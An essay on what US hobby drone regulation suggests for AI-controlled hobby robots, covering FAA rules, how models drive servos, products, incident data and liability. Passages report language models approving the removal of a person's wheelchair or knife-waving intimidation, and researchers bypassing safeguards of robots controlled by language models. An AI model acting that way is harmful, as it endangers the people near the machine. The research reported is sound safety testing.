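# What recreational drone regulation suggests for hobbyist AI-controlled hardware

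## Background on hobby drone rules and AI-controlled hobby hardware

Recreational drone regulation covers people who fly small unmanned aircraft for enjoyment rather than work. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with voluntary guidance. By 2024 it required most hobbyists to register, pass a test and fly aircraft that broadcast their position. AI-controlled hobby hardware is a newer category. It consists of robots and other powered devices that people own or build for their own interest and that an AI model at least partly controls. Examples include a desktop robot arm that takes spoken orders and a home-made rover steered by a chatbot. Few rules address such devices. Drones are a natural precedent because a hobby with its own clubs and customs became a mass consumer market within a few years, and the results of the regulations that followed are on record.

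### US drone rules from 1981 to 2024

The FAA advised model flyers before it regulated them. In November 1972 the magazine of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the national association of model flyers, carried an FAA notice asking for voluntary compliance with safety standards, including a 400-foot ceiling. The hobby site Airplanes and Rockets has a scan of the page in *Model Aircraft Operating Standards*. The better-known text is a one-page circular of June 9, 1981, the FAA's *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981). It asked modelers to choose sites away from populated areas, keep spectators away until an aircraft had proved airworthy, stay below 400 feet, notify the airport when flying within three miles of one, and give way to full-scale aircraft. The agency assumed that modelers are "concerned about safety and do exercise good judgement". The circular carried no penalty, and modelers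 did not have to tell the FAA that they flew.

The FAA thought it had the power to do more. In the agency's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014), its lawyers explained that it had always treated model aircraft as aircraft, since the statutory definition covers any contrivance invented, used or designed to fly. It had scrutinized them according to the level of risk. A 2007 policy statement kept the voluntary standards for hobbyists and excluded anyone flying for business.

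On February 14, 2012, Congress turned this custom into legal protection. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" as long as the flight met five conditions:

- The flight was strictly for hobby or recreation.
- The flyer followed community-based safety guidelines, within the programming of a nationwide organization such as the Academy.
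- The aircraft weighed no more than 55 pounds, unless such an organization had certified it.
- The aircraft gave way to manned aircraft.
- Anyone flying within five miles of an airport gave the airport and its control tower prior notice.

In 2014 the FAA read the exemption in section 336 narrowly. In its view, the section blocked only rules aimed specifically at model aircraft, so general airspace rules still applied and the agency could still act against a flyer who endangered other aircraft. The operator had to watch the aircraft with unaided eyes, which ruled out video goggles. Hobbyist status depended on the purpose of the flight, so a person who took aerial photographs for personal use qualified, but a realtor who took the same photographs for a property listing did not. In October 2014 an FAA memo, reproduced in Egan's *AC 91-57 (Cancelled)*, asked for the 1981 circular to be cancelled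 because the statute had superseded it. The FAA issued a replacement, *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (2015), in September 2015. It restated the five conditions and downgraded the 400-foot ceiling to a "best practice".

By then the people flying had changed. Traditional radio-controlled airplanes are hard to fly. Beginners crashed, looked for an instructor and usually found one at a club, where they also learned the safety code. The camera drones that sold widely in the 2010s, such as Parrot's AR.Drone of 2010 and DJI's Phantom of 2013, came out of the box nearly ready to fly, and their sensors and software held them steady in the air. A buyer could fly one over a street the same afternoon without ever having met another flyer. When the FAA issued the 2015 circular, the Academy's executive director, Dave Mathewson, told AVweb that hobbyists had "long followed voluntary safety guidelines"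 (*FAA Updates Model Aircraft Guidance*). That may well have been true of the Academy's members, but most of the new buyers had never heard of the guidelines, which spread through clubs and had no way of reaching them.

In December 2015, the FAA began requiring owners of drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) to register and to mark the aircraft with their registration number. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017 because section 336 of a 2012 law barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement that December. Meanwhile, the FAA had introduced separate rules, known as Part 107, for small drones flown for work or any other purpose that is not purely recreational.

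In October 2018 Congress replaced section 336 with a narrower exception, now 49 U.S.C. 44809. Recreational flyers, meaning people who fly only for enjoyment, still do not need the pilot certificate that Part 107 requires, but they must register, pass a knowledge test, follow the safety guidelines of a hobby organization that the FAA recognizes, and keep the aircraft in sight. They also need authorization to enter controlled airspace, which surrounds many airports. Elsewhere, the law now generally requires them to stay below 400 feet, the ceiling from the 1972 notice.

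The last large step was Remote ID, a radio broadcast of a drone's identifier, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point during flight. The FAA published the rule in January 2021 and required flyers to comply from September 2023, but held off enforcement until March 16, 2024. Clubs kept a role in the system throughout. According to the Academy of Model Aeronautics' *FAA Releases Updated Advisory Circular AC 91-57D*, after a further reauthorization law in 2024, the FAA can approve flights above 400 feet at fixed club sites in uncontrolled airspace, and schools that want to fly above 400 feet or use aircraft heavier than 55 pounds must affiliate with a recognized hobby body.

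Thirty-one years passed between the circular and the first statute. Registration, testing and Remote ID requirements then all came within a little more than eight years, most of them after people already owned the drones they covered.

### How a model drives an actuator

An actuator is a part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a valve or a relay. Suppose a hobbyist has a robot arm on a desk, with a camera above it and a laptop beside it, and says "put the red block in the cup". Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The laptop passes the text, usually with a camera image and a description of the arm, to an AI model, which may run on the laptop itself or on a company's servers. An ordinary program, the controller, converts the model's output into a target angle for each joint. If the output is a point in space, the controller uses geometry to find the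 angles that would put the gripper there. It then sends each motor its target over a cable.

Hobby arms usually use servos, which combine a small motor, gears, a position sensor and a control chip in one case. The arm in *SO-101*, an assembly guide from Hugging Face, the company best known for hosting open AI models, uses six servos. Their gears turn the output shaft once for every 345 turns of the motor, which reduces speed but increases force. This type of servo divides a full turn into 4,096 positions, so a command to rotate a joint by 30 degrees moves it about 341 positions. Many times a second, the chip measures how far the shaft is from its target and drives the motor harder the larger the gap, until the gap has almost closed.

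Commands at this level don't include the meaning of the request. The positions that would move the gripper to the cup or to somebody's fingers are both numbers within the servo's range, and the servo pushes toward either until it arrives or stalls. Any judgment about which movement is sensible has to happen at a higher level, and the form of the model's output determines how much of that judgment another program or a person can inspect.

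The most restrictive arrangement gives a language model (an AI model trained on text, and often images) a list of prewritten functions, such as *move the gripper to this point*, *close the gripper* and *turn the head left*. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to use, and the controller runs it. For the red block, the model might call the move function, then the grip function, then the move function again. The controller can reject a call with an absurd value, and the robot can do only what is on the list, but a harmless function called at the wrong moment can still knock over a cup of coffee.

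A model can also write the control program itself. Google researchers demonstrated this in 2022 under the name Code as Policies, and hobbyists now do it routinely with coding assistants. The model writes Python code that finds the block, loops until the gripper is close enough, and handles a failed grasp. This is far more flexible because the program can combine movements in ways that nobody listed, but it is also harder to check. A person can read the code before running it, though many will not, and an error in a loop can repeat the same bad command hundreds of times. Once the program exists, the robot may run it with no model connected, which makes it hard to say whether an AI model is controlling the device or only did so earlier.

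A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs joint targets directly, in short bursts repeated while the arm moves. It learns to do this from examples. Sarraf (2026), in *ThinkRobotics LeRobot SO-101 6-Axis Robotic Arm Review*, written for a retailer, describes the usual hobby workflow: the owner moves the arm by remote control, software records the motion, and the owner then trains a model to imitate it. The simplest imitation models perform one task and take no instruction; vision-language-action models add the language. In 2025 Hugging Face released a small one, SmolVLA, that fits on a single consumer graphics card. These models output a stream of angles, with no function name or line of code for anyone to review beforehand. A controller can still cap speed or range, but it has no statement of what the movement is for.

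Builders mix these designs freely. For example, a language model may plan the job and call a vision-language-action model as one of its functions. Builders can also swap models, because many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them without the developer's servers. *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI* (Papp, 2026) describes a guide to running a small robot's whole conversation system on the owner's hardware. In such a setup, the company that trained the model cannot see the requests, refuse them or switch the service off.

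### What a hobbyist can buy in late 2026

The SO-101 is the standard entry-level robotic arm for hobbyists. Its design is open, and Hugging Face publishes the parts list and 3D-printing files. The owner buys the motors, prints the frame and screws the arm together. LeRobot, the company's free software library, handles recording and training. Shops also sell the arm in more or less complete kits. SpecPicks' *AI Robotic Arm Kit with Servo Motors* lists a kit without the printed parts, while Waveshare's *SO-ARM100 / 101 Open-Source 6-Axis Robotic Arm* offers a bundle with a small Nvidia computer that can run the model beside the arm. Other projects build on the same design. XLeRobot, for example, puts two of the arms on an IKEA cart, and its kit has sold for $579, without the cart or battery, since September 2025.

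Reachy Mini, from Hugging Face and its French subsidiary Pollen Robotics, is a desktop robot with a moving head, two antennas and no limbs. It also comes as a kit, but building it requires no printer or soldering (Pollen Robotics, *Reachy Mini*, official store page). Owners program it in Python or install apps with one click, including a conversation app that runs on language models (Hugging Face, *Reachy Mini*, documentation). At launch the company sold it "as-is, without warranties or guarantees" (Hugging Face, *Reachy Mini*, 2025). At a trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a Reachy Mini that read a to-do list off a wall and sent emails, and called such a thing "utterly trivial now". Geerling tried to reproduce the setup and found that doing so was not trivial (*Testing Reachy Mini*, 2026).

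Two other products from 2026 have more physical ability. Hugging Face's Microduck is a walking robot with a gripper for a beak. In *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*, Fried (2026) describes it as a machine for developers who want to teach it new behavior by trial and error. Popa (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates* that it can lift about 100 grams. The Nori A3 is a two-armed household robot from a San Francisco startup. Nori Robotics' *NORI A3* describes a planned marketplace where owners can share the skills they have trained.

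The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells the cheapest full-size machinery. Its R1 is a walking humanoid about as tall as a seven-year-old child, and it arrives assembled. It is less clear than the advertising suggests that an owner can put a different AI model in charge of it. Xinhua reported in *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) that the robot supports "development and customization", but Unitree restricts that to the EDU version on its shop page, and buyers must ask for that version's price. Xinhua also reported a price cut from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, but the lower price looks more like that of a cheaper variant. A day earlier, 王 (2026) gave a price list in a Beijing newspaper article, *宇树R1人形机器人开放现货销售，起售价2.99万元*, with the standard R1 still at 39,900 yuan and a simpler model, the R1 AIR, at 29,900.

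| Device | Price before shipping | Size and ability |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm | $360 for a kit without printed parts (SpecPicks, May 2026); $1,115.99 with onboard computer (Waveshare, July 2026) | Six servos; fixed to a desk |
| Reachy Mini | $399, or $499 with battery and onboard computer (Pollen Robotics, August 2026) | 28 cm, 1.5 kg; nine servos; cannot grip or travel |
| Microduck | $399, on preorder for delivery by Christmas 2026 (Fried) | About 25 cm, under 0.9 kg; walks and picks up small objects |
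| Nori A3 | $1,688, shipping from fall 2026 (Nori Robotics) | Two arms, each lifting 1.5 kg |
| Unitree R1 AIR and R1 | $4,900 and $5,900 (Unitree, July 2026) | 123 cm, 27 to 29 kg; 20 or 26 joints; arms carry about 2 kg |

Unitree sells cheaper robots with fewer parts, including a two-armed humanoid from $3,930 (CnTechPost, *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930*, 2026) and a single seven-axis arm from 9,900 yuan, roughly $1,400 (TechNode, *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900*, 2026). The average price of its humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to the company's prospectus, quoted in 中国基金报's *宇树科技R1人形机器人降价* (2026). Some of that drop must come from selling smaller machines. Builders can also avoid buying a finished robot. Papp's *Low(er)-Cost Humanoid Robot Leverages DIY Actuators* (2026) covers the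 Berkeley Humanoid Lite, an open design whose 3D-printed actuators make up most of its frame.

Sales are still small. One seller had shipped more than 5,000 SO-101 arms by September 2025, according to XLeRobot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fried that the best-selling robots have sold around 20,000 units, and that selling 50,000 Microducks would be a great success. Anyone writing rules for these devices in 2026 would be acting before the mass market arrives, which is earlier than the FAA acted on drones.

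### Four differences between drones and hobby robots

The plainest difference is where the machines operate. A drone shares public airspace with airliners and helicopters, and its operator can send it over strangers within seconds of take-off. Most hobby robots stay on a desk or inside a home, where the people within reach are the owner, the household and guests. That weakens the argument for a national rule about use, since the owner already decides who comes near. The argument still has some force, because a rover can drive along a sidewalk and a walking humanoid can leave the house. In November 2026 Unitree took 1,000 launch-day orders for a consumer robot dog that weighs about 19 kilograms and moves at up to two meters per second, according to Global Times' *Unitree's first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026).

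Most drones come complete from a manufacturer, so a regulator can put duties on that manufacturer and expect them to cover nearly every drone. An SO-101, by contrast, may combine a published design, motors from one company, a frame the owner printed, a model a stranger uploaded and training data the owner recorded, so no single party makes the robot the way DJI makes a drone. But many model flyers still build their own aircraft, as they have for decades, and the cheapest R1 is a sealed product with the manufacturer's own model inside.

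Drone law assumes a human pilot. In its 2014 interpretation, the FAA defined the operator, for the rule on keeping the aircraft in sight, as "the person manipulating the model aircraft's controls". Many drones can hover or fly home by themselves, but somebody normally holds the controller and chooses where the aircraft goes. When someone asks a robot for the red block, they specify the result and the AI model determines the movements. That person may be in another room, or may have set a task that runs every morning. Knowledge tests and line-of-sight rules work by changing what a pilot does, and an AI-controlled robot may not have a pilot. Robots that an owner drives by remote control, as SO-101 owners do when they record training examples, are much closer to the drone case.

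The remaining difference is that hobby drones had a regulator from the start. The statutory definition of an aircraft is so broad that every hobby drone in the United States fell under the FAA as soon as somebody built it. The agency could therefore tighten its rules without first establishing its authority over drones, although Congress and the courts sometimes limited how it could do so. No agency has the job of deciding how a private person may use a hobby robot, though product safety law applies to sellers and owners can face injury claims. Guidance comes mostly from the companies that sell the robots. On the R1's specification page, Unitree warns of the robot's "immense power output", tells users to keep a sufficient distance at all times, asks them not to make dangerous modifications, and reminds them to comply with local laws and regulations, without naming any.

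## Establishing what harm the devices do

To judge whether a hobby device is dangerous, a regulator needs to know how often it injures someone or damages something, and how much people use it. For most of the time the United States was writing its drone rules, the FAA knew neither. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FAA's "lack of reliable data on unsafe use of small UAS", meaning small drones. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) quotes that criticism. It is the final report of A50, an FAA-funded university project that set out to measure how people fly. Regulators also have reports from people who think they have seen a drone, and evidence from a few collisions that caused damage. How dangerous drones look depends a good deal on which of these sources one reads.

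### Sighting reports

Pilots, police and members of the public tell the FAA about drones in places where they should not be. The agency receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives the quarterly counts. Reports rose from 320 in the first quarter of 2026 to 601 in the second, but people fly more in warm weather, and the second quarter of 2025 had 617. The fourth-quarter count fell from 382 in 2019, the earliest year in Magill's comparison, to 304 in 2025.

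The FAA lists the date and place of each sighting, the altitude of the crewed aircraft, whether its pilot took evasive action and whether anyone told the police. None of this establishes that a drone was there, and some of the altitudes give reason to doubt the reports. Magill cites reports from pilots at 2,000 feet in Michigan, 4,000 feet near Philadelphia and 4,300 feet in Texas, many times higher than hobbyists are normally allowed to fly.

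Three reports from the New York area in June 2026 show why pilots' reports of drones need checking. A United Airlines crew reported a possible drone on approach to Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of one after a review with the FBI, two police forces and other law enforcement partners. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near Kennedy airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. The same day a helicopter pilot reported a close pass by a remote-controlled airplane, which the FAA was still investigating when Magill wrote about all three incidents in *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (ASIS International, 2026), an article for security managers. The article says the incidents "represent a rising problem", but the FAA's own counts do not support that.

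A police search can miss a real drone because many flights probably end before an officer arrives. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) explains that local police are expected to respond first. Of the 4,351 flights that ASSURE could time, 38 percent lasted less than five minutes and nearly 90 percent lasted less than 35.

The reports also mix trivial events with serious ones. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drone Sightings and Near Misses* (2015) sorted early FAA reports into the two groups in its title. One "sighting" was a drone with several lights about 100 feet above a house in Arizona. Another was a drone that hit a bystander in the midsection while landing outside a football stadium in Alabama, apparently without injuring the person. Because events were sorted by how close a drone came to an aircraft, the one event in which a drone touched somebody was put in the milder group.

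Gatwick, an airport south of London, is the best-known case. On the evening of December 19, 2018, witnesses reported two drones above the airfield. The airport suspended flights for 30 hours, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers, according to BBC's *Gatwick Airport drone attack*. Police detained a couple and released them. Within days, a senior detective accepted that people who reported drones after the first alarm might have been mistaken, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). The chief constable admitted that some witnesses might have seen the police's own drones, and his force ruled out any link to two damaged drones that searchers had recovered, according to AirlineRatings' *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*.

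Reports kept coming in anyway. Police were looking into 67 sightings in the first days and eventually counted 129 reports, 109 of them from "credible witnesses", which FlightGlobal explains as people such as pilots, airport staff and police officers who were used to working at Gatwick. The force concluded from their statements that at least two drones had flown. But knowing an airport well doesn't necessarily help someone recognize a small object in a dark sky, and a witness who has heard that drones closed the runway is primed to see one. Police ruled out 96 people of interest, spent £790,000 and identified no culprit. DroneXL (2021), a drone news site, wrote that nobody had provided evidence of the flights. Outsiders can't easily check, because in ICO's *Sussex Police* (2023), Britain's information regulator upheld the force's refusal to confirm or deny that it held the records a member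 of the public had requested.

The Copenhagen case was similar. The airport closed on September 22, 2025, after reports of flying objects, and many people suspected an attack. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, reported for Reuters that after nine months police had found no proof that the objects were drones. McNabb (2026), in *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown*, adds that police could not rule drones out either. The stranded passengers in both cities were harmed, but the immediate cause was that nobody on the ground could tell whether a drone was there.

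NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for pilots and controllers, advises treating the number of reports as a minimum. If 881 people report that an aircraft strayed from its track, at least 881 such events took place, but nobody knows how many went unreported. NASA therefore considers the written accounts more valuable than the totals, because they explain why something went wrong. The number of drone sightings doesn't even supply a minimum, because a pilot who strays off track usually knows it, but one who reports a drone may have seen a bird or a balloon.

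### Confirmed collisions

On January 9, 2025, Peter Akemann launched a DJI Mini 3 Pro from the roof of a parking structure near Los Angeles to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it more than 1.5 miles toward the fire and lost sight of it. The drone collided with a Canadian Super Scooper firefighting aircraft and punched a six-inch hole in the front edge of its left wing, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. The collision destroyed the drone and grounded the aircraft for about five days, Winton and Fry reported in the Los Angeles Times.

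Investigators traced the drone to Akemann, who admitted flying it in a plea agreement that the Justice Department announced the same month. He was sentenced to two weeks in prison and ordered to pay $147,000 in restitution, which covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the aircraft, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). That is probably the firmest dollar figure for a hobby drone accident, though it excludes any fire damage that occurred while the aircraft was grounded. The authorities saw no indication that Akemann meant to hit anything, according to KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced*. The drone came from a product line that weighs less than 250 grams, light enough to be exempt from the registration rule for hobbyists.

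ASSURE describes two more collisions. In one, on December 30, 2023, a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter about 200 feet above Daytona Beach, Florida. The helicopter, which was carrying three passengers, landed safely with about $60,000 of damage to its main blade. The drone's operator was reportedly filming for a construction company, not flying as a hobby.

The other collision came to light only because the researchers had a radio receiver nearby. In February 2024 a 249-gram DJI Mini 3 struck the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at a height of about 658 feet and fell to the street in 8.3 seconds, reaching roughly 66 miles per hour. The drone began signaling an emergency a little over a minute into the flight. Its broadcast recorded its route but not the reason for it. The researchers think the drone was flying itself back to its starting point and the building was in the way. If so, software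 set the path that led to the crash.

Unlike sightings, confirmed events like these give a regulator the drone's weight, the damage, the height and often the pilot's account. They reveal little about how often collisions happen, because a collision usually becomes known only if it leaves a mark on something valuable. There is also no count of flights to compare them with. The FAA explains in the introduction to its yearly survey of drone operators that most operators can fly without reporting how often, how long or where. The agency has a form that would solve this problem. The FAA's *UAS Monthly Flight Reports User Guide* (2020) describes how the form combines flight data with records of accidents and anomalies, but ordinary hobbyists don't have to file it.

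### Measured flights

A50 gives a count of flights, but only for a few places. From November 2023 to November 2024, the team used seven receivers to pick up Remote ID broadcasts at five sites, four in Indiana and one in Daytona Beach. The signal doesn't mark where one flight ends and the next begins, so the researchers counted detections of the same drone at least 20 minutes apart as separate flights, which gave a total of 6,311.

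The median flight went no farther than about 620 feet from the operator, and most flights took place in daylight. But of the 6,037 flights with usable altitude data, 22 percent went above 400 feet at some point, and 13 percent reached 500 feet or more, where crewed aircraft routinely fly. About 14 percent of the position messages came from above 400 feet, so drones spent less time there than the share of flights suggests. Only 2.3 percent of flights exceeded 1,200 feet. ASSURE observed that the high flights stopped at about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in DJI's app. This makes a pilot's report of a hobby drone at 4,000 feet harder to believe, although owners can remove the limit with software from the internet.

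The FAA divides the airspace near airports into a grid and publishes the maximum height at which it can approve a drone flight in each square without further study. Around Columbus, Indiana, 53 percent of flights exceeded the limit for their square, compared with 48 percent around Daytona Beach and 26 percent around Terre Haute, Indiana. Some of these flights were surely legal. The limit is zero in some squares, and operators such as Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, beside the Daytona Beach airport, hold special permissions that the researchers could not match to particular flights.

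Hospital helicopter pads were a clearer worry. Every flight that came within half a nautical mile of a landing place was near a heliport. Standard aviation charts leave out many heliports, and a pad on a hospital roof is hard to recognize from the street. Better maps might reduce these flights, which a campaign against reckless pilots would do little to prevent.

The researchers also compared their flight data with the FAA's sighting reports. Over ten years, people reported 21 drones around Daytona Beach and seven around the two Indiana airports combined. In about a year, the receivers picked up 1,120 flights inside the three airports' grids. The places with the most drone flights did not predict where sightings occurred, though 28 reports are too few to be conclusive.

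A larger project, A83, followed, using 166 sensors at 64 locations, according to DroneXL (2026). Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* summarizes the results for 2025. Only 5.3 percent of operations were above 500 feet, and 92.6 percent stayed within half a nautical mile of the operator. But 58 percent exceeded the airport grid limits where those applied, and 30 percent of the data points were closer to a heliport than to an airport. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, the project's own page, calls the findings preliminary and notes problems with data quality. The lower share above 500 feet doesn't show that flyers have improved since A50, because the two projects used different sites.

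Both projects detect only drones that broadcast Remote ID, and in April 2025 fewer than a third of recreational registrations listed Remote ID equipment. Two-thirds of the messages in A50 came from within a mile of a receiver. People who ignore the Remote ID rule may well ignore the height limit too, in which case the real figures are worse. But many drones without the equipment are home-built models that fly low over club fields.

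A receiver also can't detect intent. One flight in A50 started at a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute and passed over a federal prison and a county jail. The pilot could have been rehearsing a smuggling run or might not have known the prison and jail were there. While flights were restricted for a VIP visit to Indianapolis, the team detected two drones close to the protected site and suspected that one belonged to the police.

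### What the record of robot injuries contains

AI-controlled hobby hardware has no equivalent of A50, and hardly any confirmed cases. The best long-run record of robot injuries comes from factories. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years, mostly involving stationary industrial machines, by searching the written descriptions in a national register of workplace deaths for words such as "robot". This method works because the government tries to count every death at work, but no one keeps a comparable register of accidents with hobby hardware.

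The closest equivalent for consumer products is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's injury surveillance system, which draws on about 100 hospital emergency departments. Hospital staff record the injury, the patient's age, the type of product and a short description. The records have no field for the software controlling the product, and the patient may not know what it was. The system also misses people who treat their injuries at home, as most would after a pinch from a small servo.

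News reports fill some of the gap, but like drone sightings, they are biased toward dramatic incidents. In July 2022 The Guardian reported in *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* that a robot arm at a Moscow tournament had closed on a boy's hand. Organizers said he had moved before the machine finished its turn. Australia's ABC News reported that in 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted insults through the speakers. Neither case involved a hobby kit or a language model choosing the movements, but they show that a small consumer-scale robot can injure a child and that the person controlling a robot may not be its owner.

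The short list does not prove that the devices are safe. Suppose 20,000 robots of one model are in use, roughly what the best sellers have reached, and nobody reports a serious injury for a year. If each robot has a probability *p* of causing one in that year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^20,000, or approximately e^(−20,000*p*). This drops to 5 percent when 20,000*p* is about 3. A year without a reported injury therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 3 in 20,000. A risk just below that would mean around 150 serious injuries a year among a million robots. The calculation also assumes that every serious injury is reported, and some won't be.

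### Tests of language models in control of robots

With so few incidents to study, researchers have tested the models instead. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, described tasks to several chatbots and asked whether a robot should carry them out. The models approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user, and one accepted waving a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. These were written answers from models that were current around 2024, and no robot carried out the tasks. The results show what a planner might agree to, but not whether a machine with a weak gripper could do it.

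Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark covers more situations. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built test scenarios from photographs and hospital injury reports, then compared the models' judgments of what a robot should do with people's. They also gave the models a "constitution", a written list of rules for the robot. With the best one, the models' judgments matched people's 84.3 percent of the time. The researchers chose scenarios in which something could go wrong, so the remaining 15.7 percent should not be read as an accident rate. A regulator would still do well to build tests from injury records, because the questions would then reflect ways people really get hurt.

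In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, had language models control a real robot vacuum. The models had to complete the steps of delivering butter to someone in an office, such as finding the right package, noticing that the person had moved and waiting for them to collect it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people controlling the robot averaged 95 percent. The models struggled most with planning multi-step routes and understanding what people around them wanted.

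A low score of this kind doesn't mean a robot is dangerous. A robot that fails to find the butter hurts nobody, and a more capable model may raise the risk by making it practical to give the robot heavier or hotter things to carry. Developers have also replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so a rule based on the 40 percent score would reflect equipment that few people still use.

The most instructive event was an accidental near-collision during *Project Fetch* (2025). Anthropic divided eight employees without robotics experience into two teams and asked each to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use the company's model, Claude, completed seven of eight tasks, against six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. But the team with Claude also told its robot to walk forward at one meter per second for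 five seconds when the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Claude's help made the beginners faster, but it also let them operate a heavy moving machine before they had learned to check the distance.

Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. Researchers have bypassed the safeguards of language-model-controlled robots in tests, which shows that misuse is possible but not how many owners would try it.

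### Telling accident, misuse and model error apart

A regulator needs to separate these causes because each calls for a different rule. Product standards should cover a weak gearbox, the police should handle an owner who sets a robot on a neighbor, and whoever supplied or chose the model should deal with one that misjudges a harmless request. The drone record suggests that these causes are easy to confuse. Akemann admitted flying recklessly, but the authorities saw no sign that he meant to hit the aircraft. Any useful form would have to record carelessness separately from intent to harm.

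The way these robots work offers a method: an investigator can compare the person's request, the model's output and the movement of the motors. If the request was harmful, the case is misuse. If the request was harmless but the model ordered a dangerous movement, the model made a mistaken choice. If the request and the order were both sensible and the arm still swung the wrong way, a part or the control program failed. And sometimes everything worked and a child reached in at the wrong moment. To make the comparison, an incident report would need the following:

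| What to collect | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The request, its time and who could log in | Whether someone wanted the harm, and whether that person was the owner |
| The model's name and version, and its output | Whether the model chose the dangerous movement |
| The camera images and readings the model received | Whether it had the information to choose better |
| The motor commands and measured positions | Whether the machine did what the software ordered |
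| Any changes to parts, speed limits or code | Whether the owner had altered the product |
| The injury or damage, and what the robot was carrying | How serious the event was |
| Hours of use under AI control | How often such events occur |

The method is harder to apply to cases like the robot dog in Project Fetch. Nobody wanted a collision, and the robot followed its program exactly, but the program specified the wrong distance. To decide whether to blame the model or the people who ran the code without checking it, an investigator would need the conversation as well as the code. Vision-language-action models are even harder to investigate because they leave no stated plan to read. An investigator may have to replay the camera images through the same version of the model, which may no longer exist if the owner has since retrained it.

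Collecting this data can invade privacy, because a log with camera images is a recording of somebody's home. If the model runs on the owner's computer, the owner also holds the only copy of the log and has a reason to delete it if it points to their negligence. A sensible compromise would be to keep the last few minutes on the device, as a car's crash recorder does with the last few seconds, and ask for them only after an injury or serious damage.

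Hours of use, however, have to come from robots that have not hurt anyone. A regulator could pay a few hundred owners to let their software count sessions. A small sample can be informative, as A50 yielded a great deal of information from seven receivers. The volunteers would probably be more careful than average, so the results would need the same caution as the Remote ID figures. Asking them about near misses would also be worthwhile. The dog that almost ran into a table would never have appeared in a hospital's records, but that incident is more useful to a rule-maker than most of the 601 drone sightings from the spring of 2026.

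## Settling who may regulate and who is answerable

Incident reports are useful only if an authority can act on them. The FAA spent much of the 2010s finding out how far its power over hobby drones extended. It won one case, lost another and twice needed Congress to change the law. Authority over hobby robots has not been tested in this way. Much of the law already applies to the companies that sell them, and some applies to people who build their own.

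### Whether a model aircraft is an aircraft

On October 17, 2011, Raphael Pirker flew a remote-controlled plane around the University of Virginia to film the campus for a client. The flight led to *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), a ruling by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals in FAA penalty cases. The FAA alleged that Pirker had flown as low as 10 feet and as high as 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with moving vehicles, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to get out of the way. The agency had no drone-specific regulation, so it fined him $10,000 under the general rule against operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly.

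Pirker replied that a model aircraft was not an "aircraft", and in March 2014 an administrative law judge agreed. The judge relied partly on the FAA's advice to hobbyists, which had set separate, voluntary standards for "model aircraft" since 1981. He inferred that the agency had put them in a different class. He also thought that if model aircraft counted as "aircraft", anyone who threw a paper airplane might have to follow the flight rules.

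The board reversed him that November. It called the federal definitions of an aircraft "as broad as they are clear" and found no exception in them for models. It added that the 1958 version had expressly covered contrivances invented later. It also found nothing in the voluntary standards that gave up the FAA's power to act against a dangerous flight.

The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly, but he settled first. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that he paid $1,100 and did not admit guilt. The FAA took more than three years to establish that it could punish someone for flying at a pedestrian, and for eight months of that time the judge's ruling cast doubt on whether any federal safety rule covered small drones.

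An agency that publishes friendly advice for robot owners could face the same argument later. The agency could easily add a sentence saying that the advice does not limit its existing powers.

### An exemption meant for club flyers

By the time the board ruled, section 336 of the 2012 law already gave hobbyists their own exemption. The most troublesome of its five conditions tied that exemption to a national hobby organization, in practice usually the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA).

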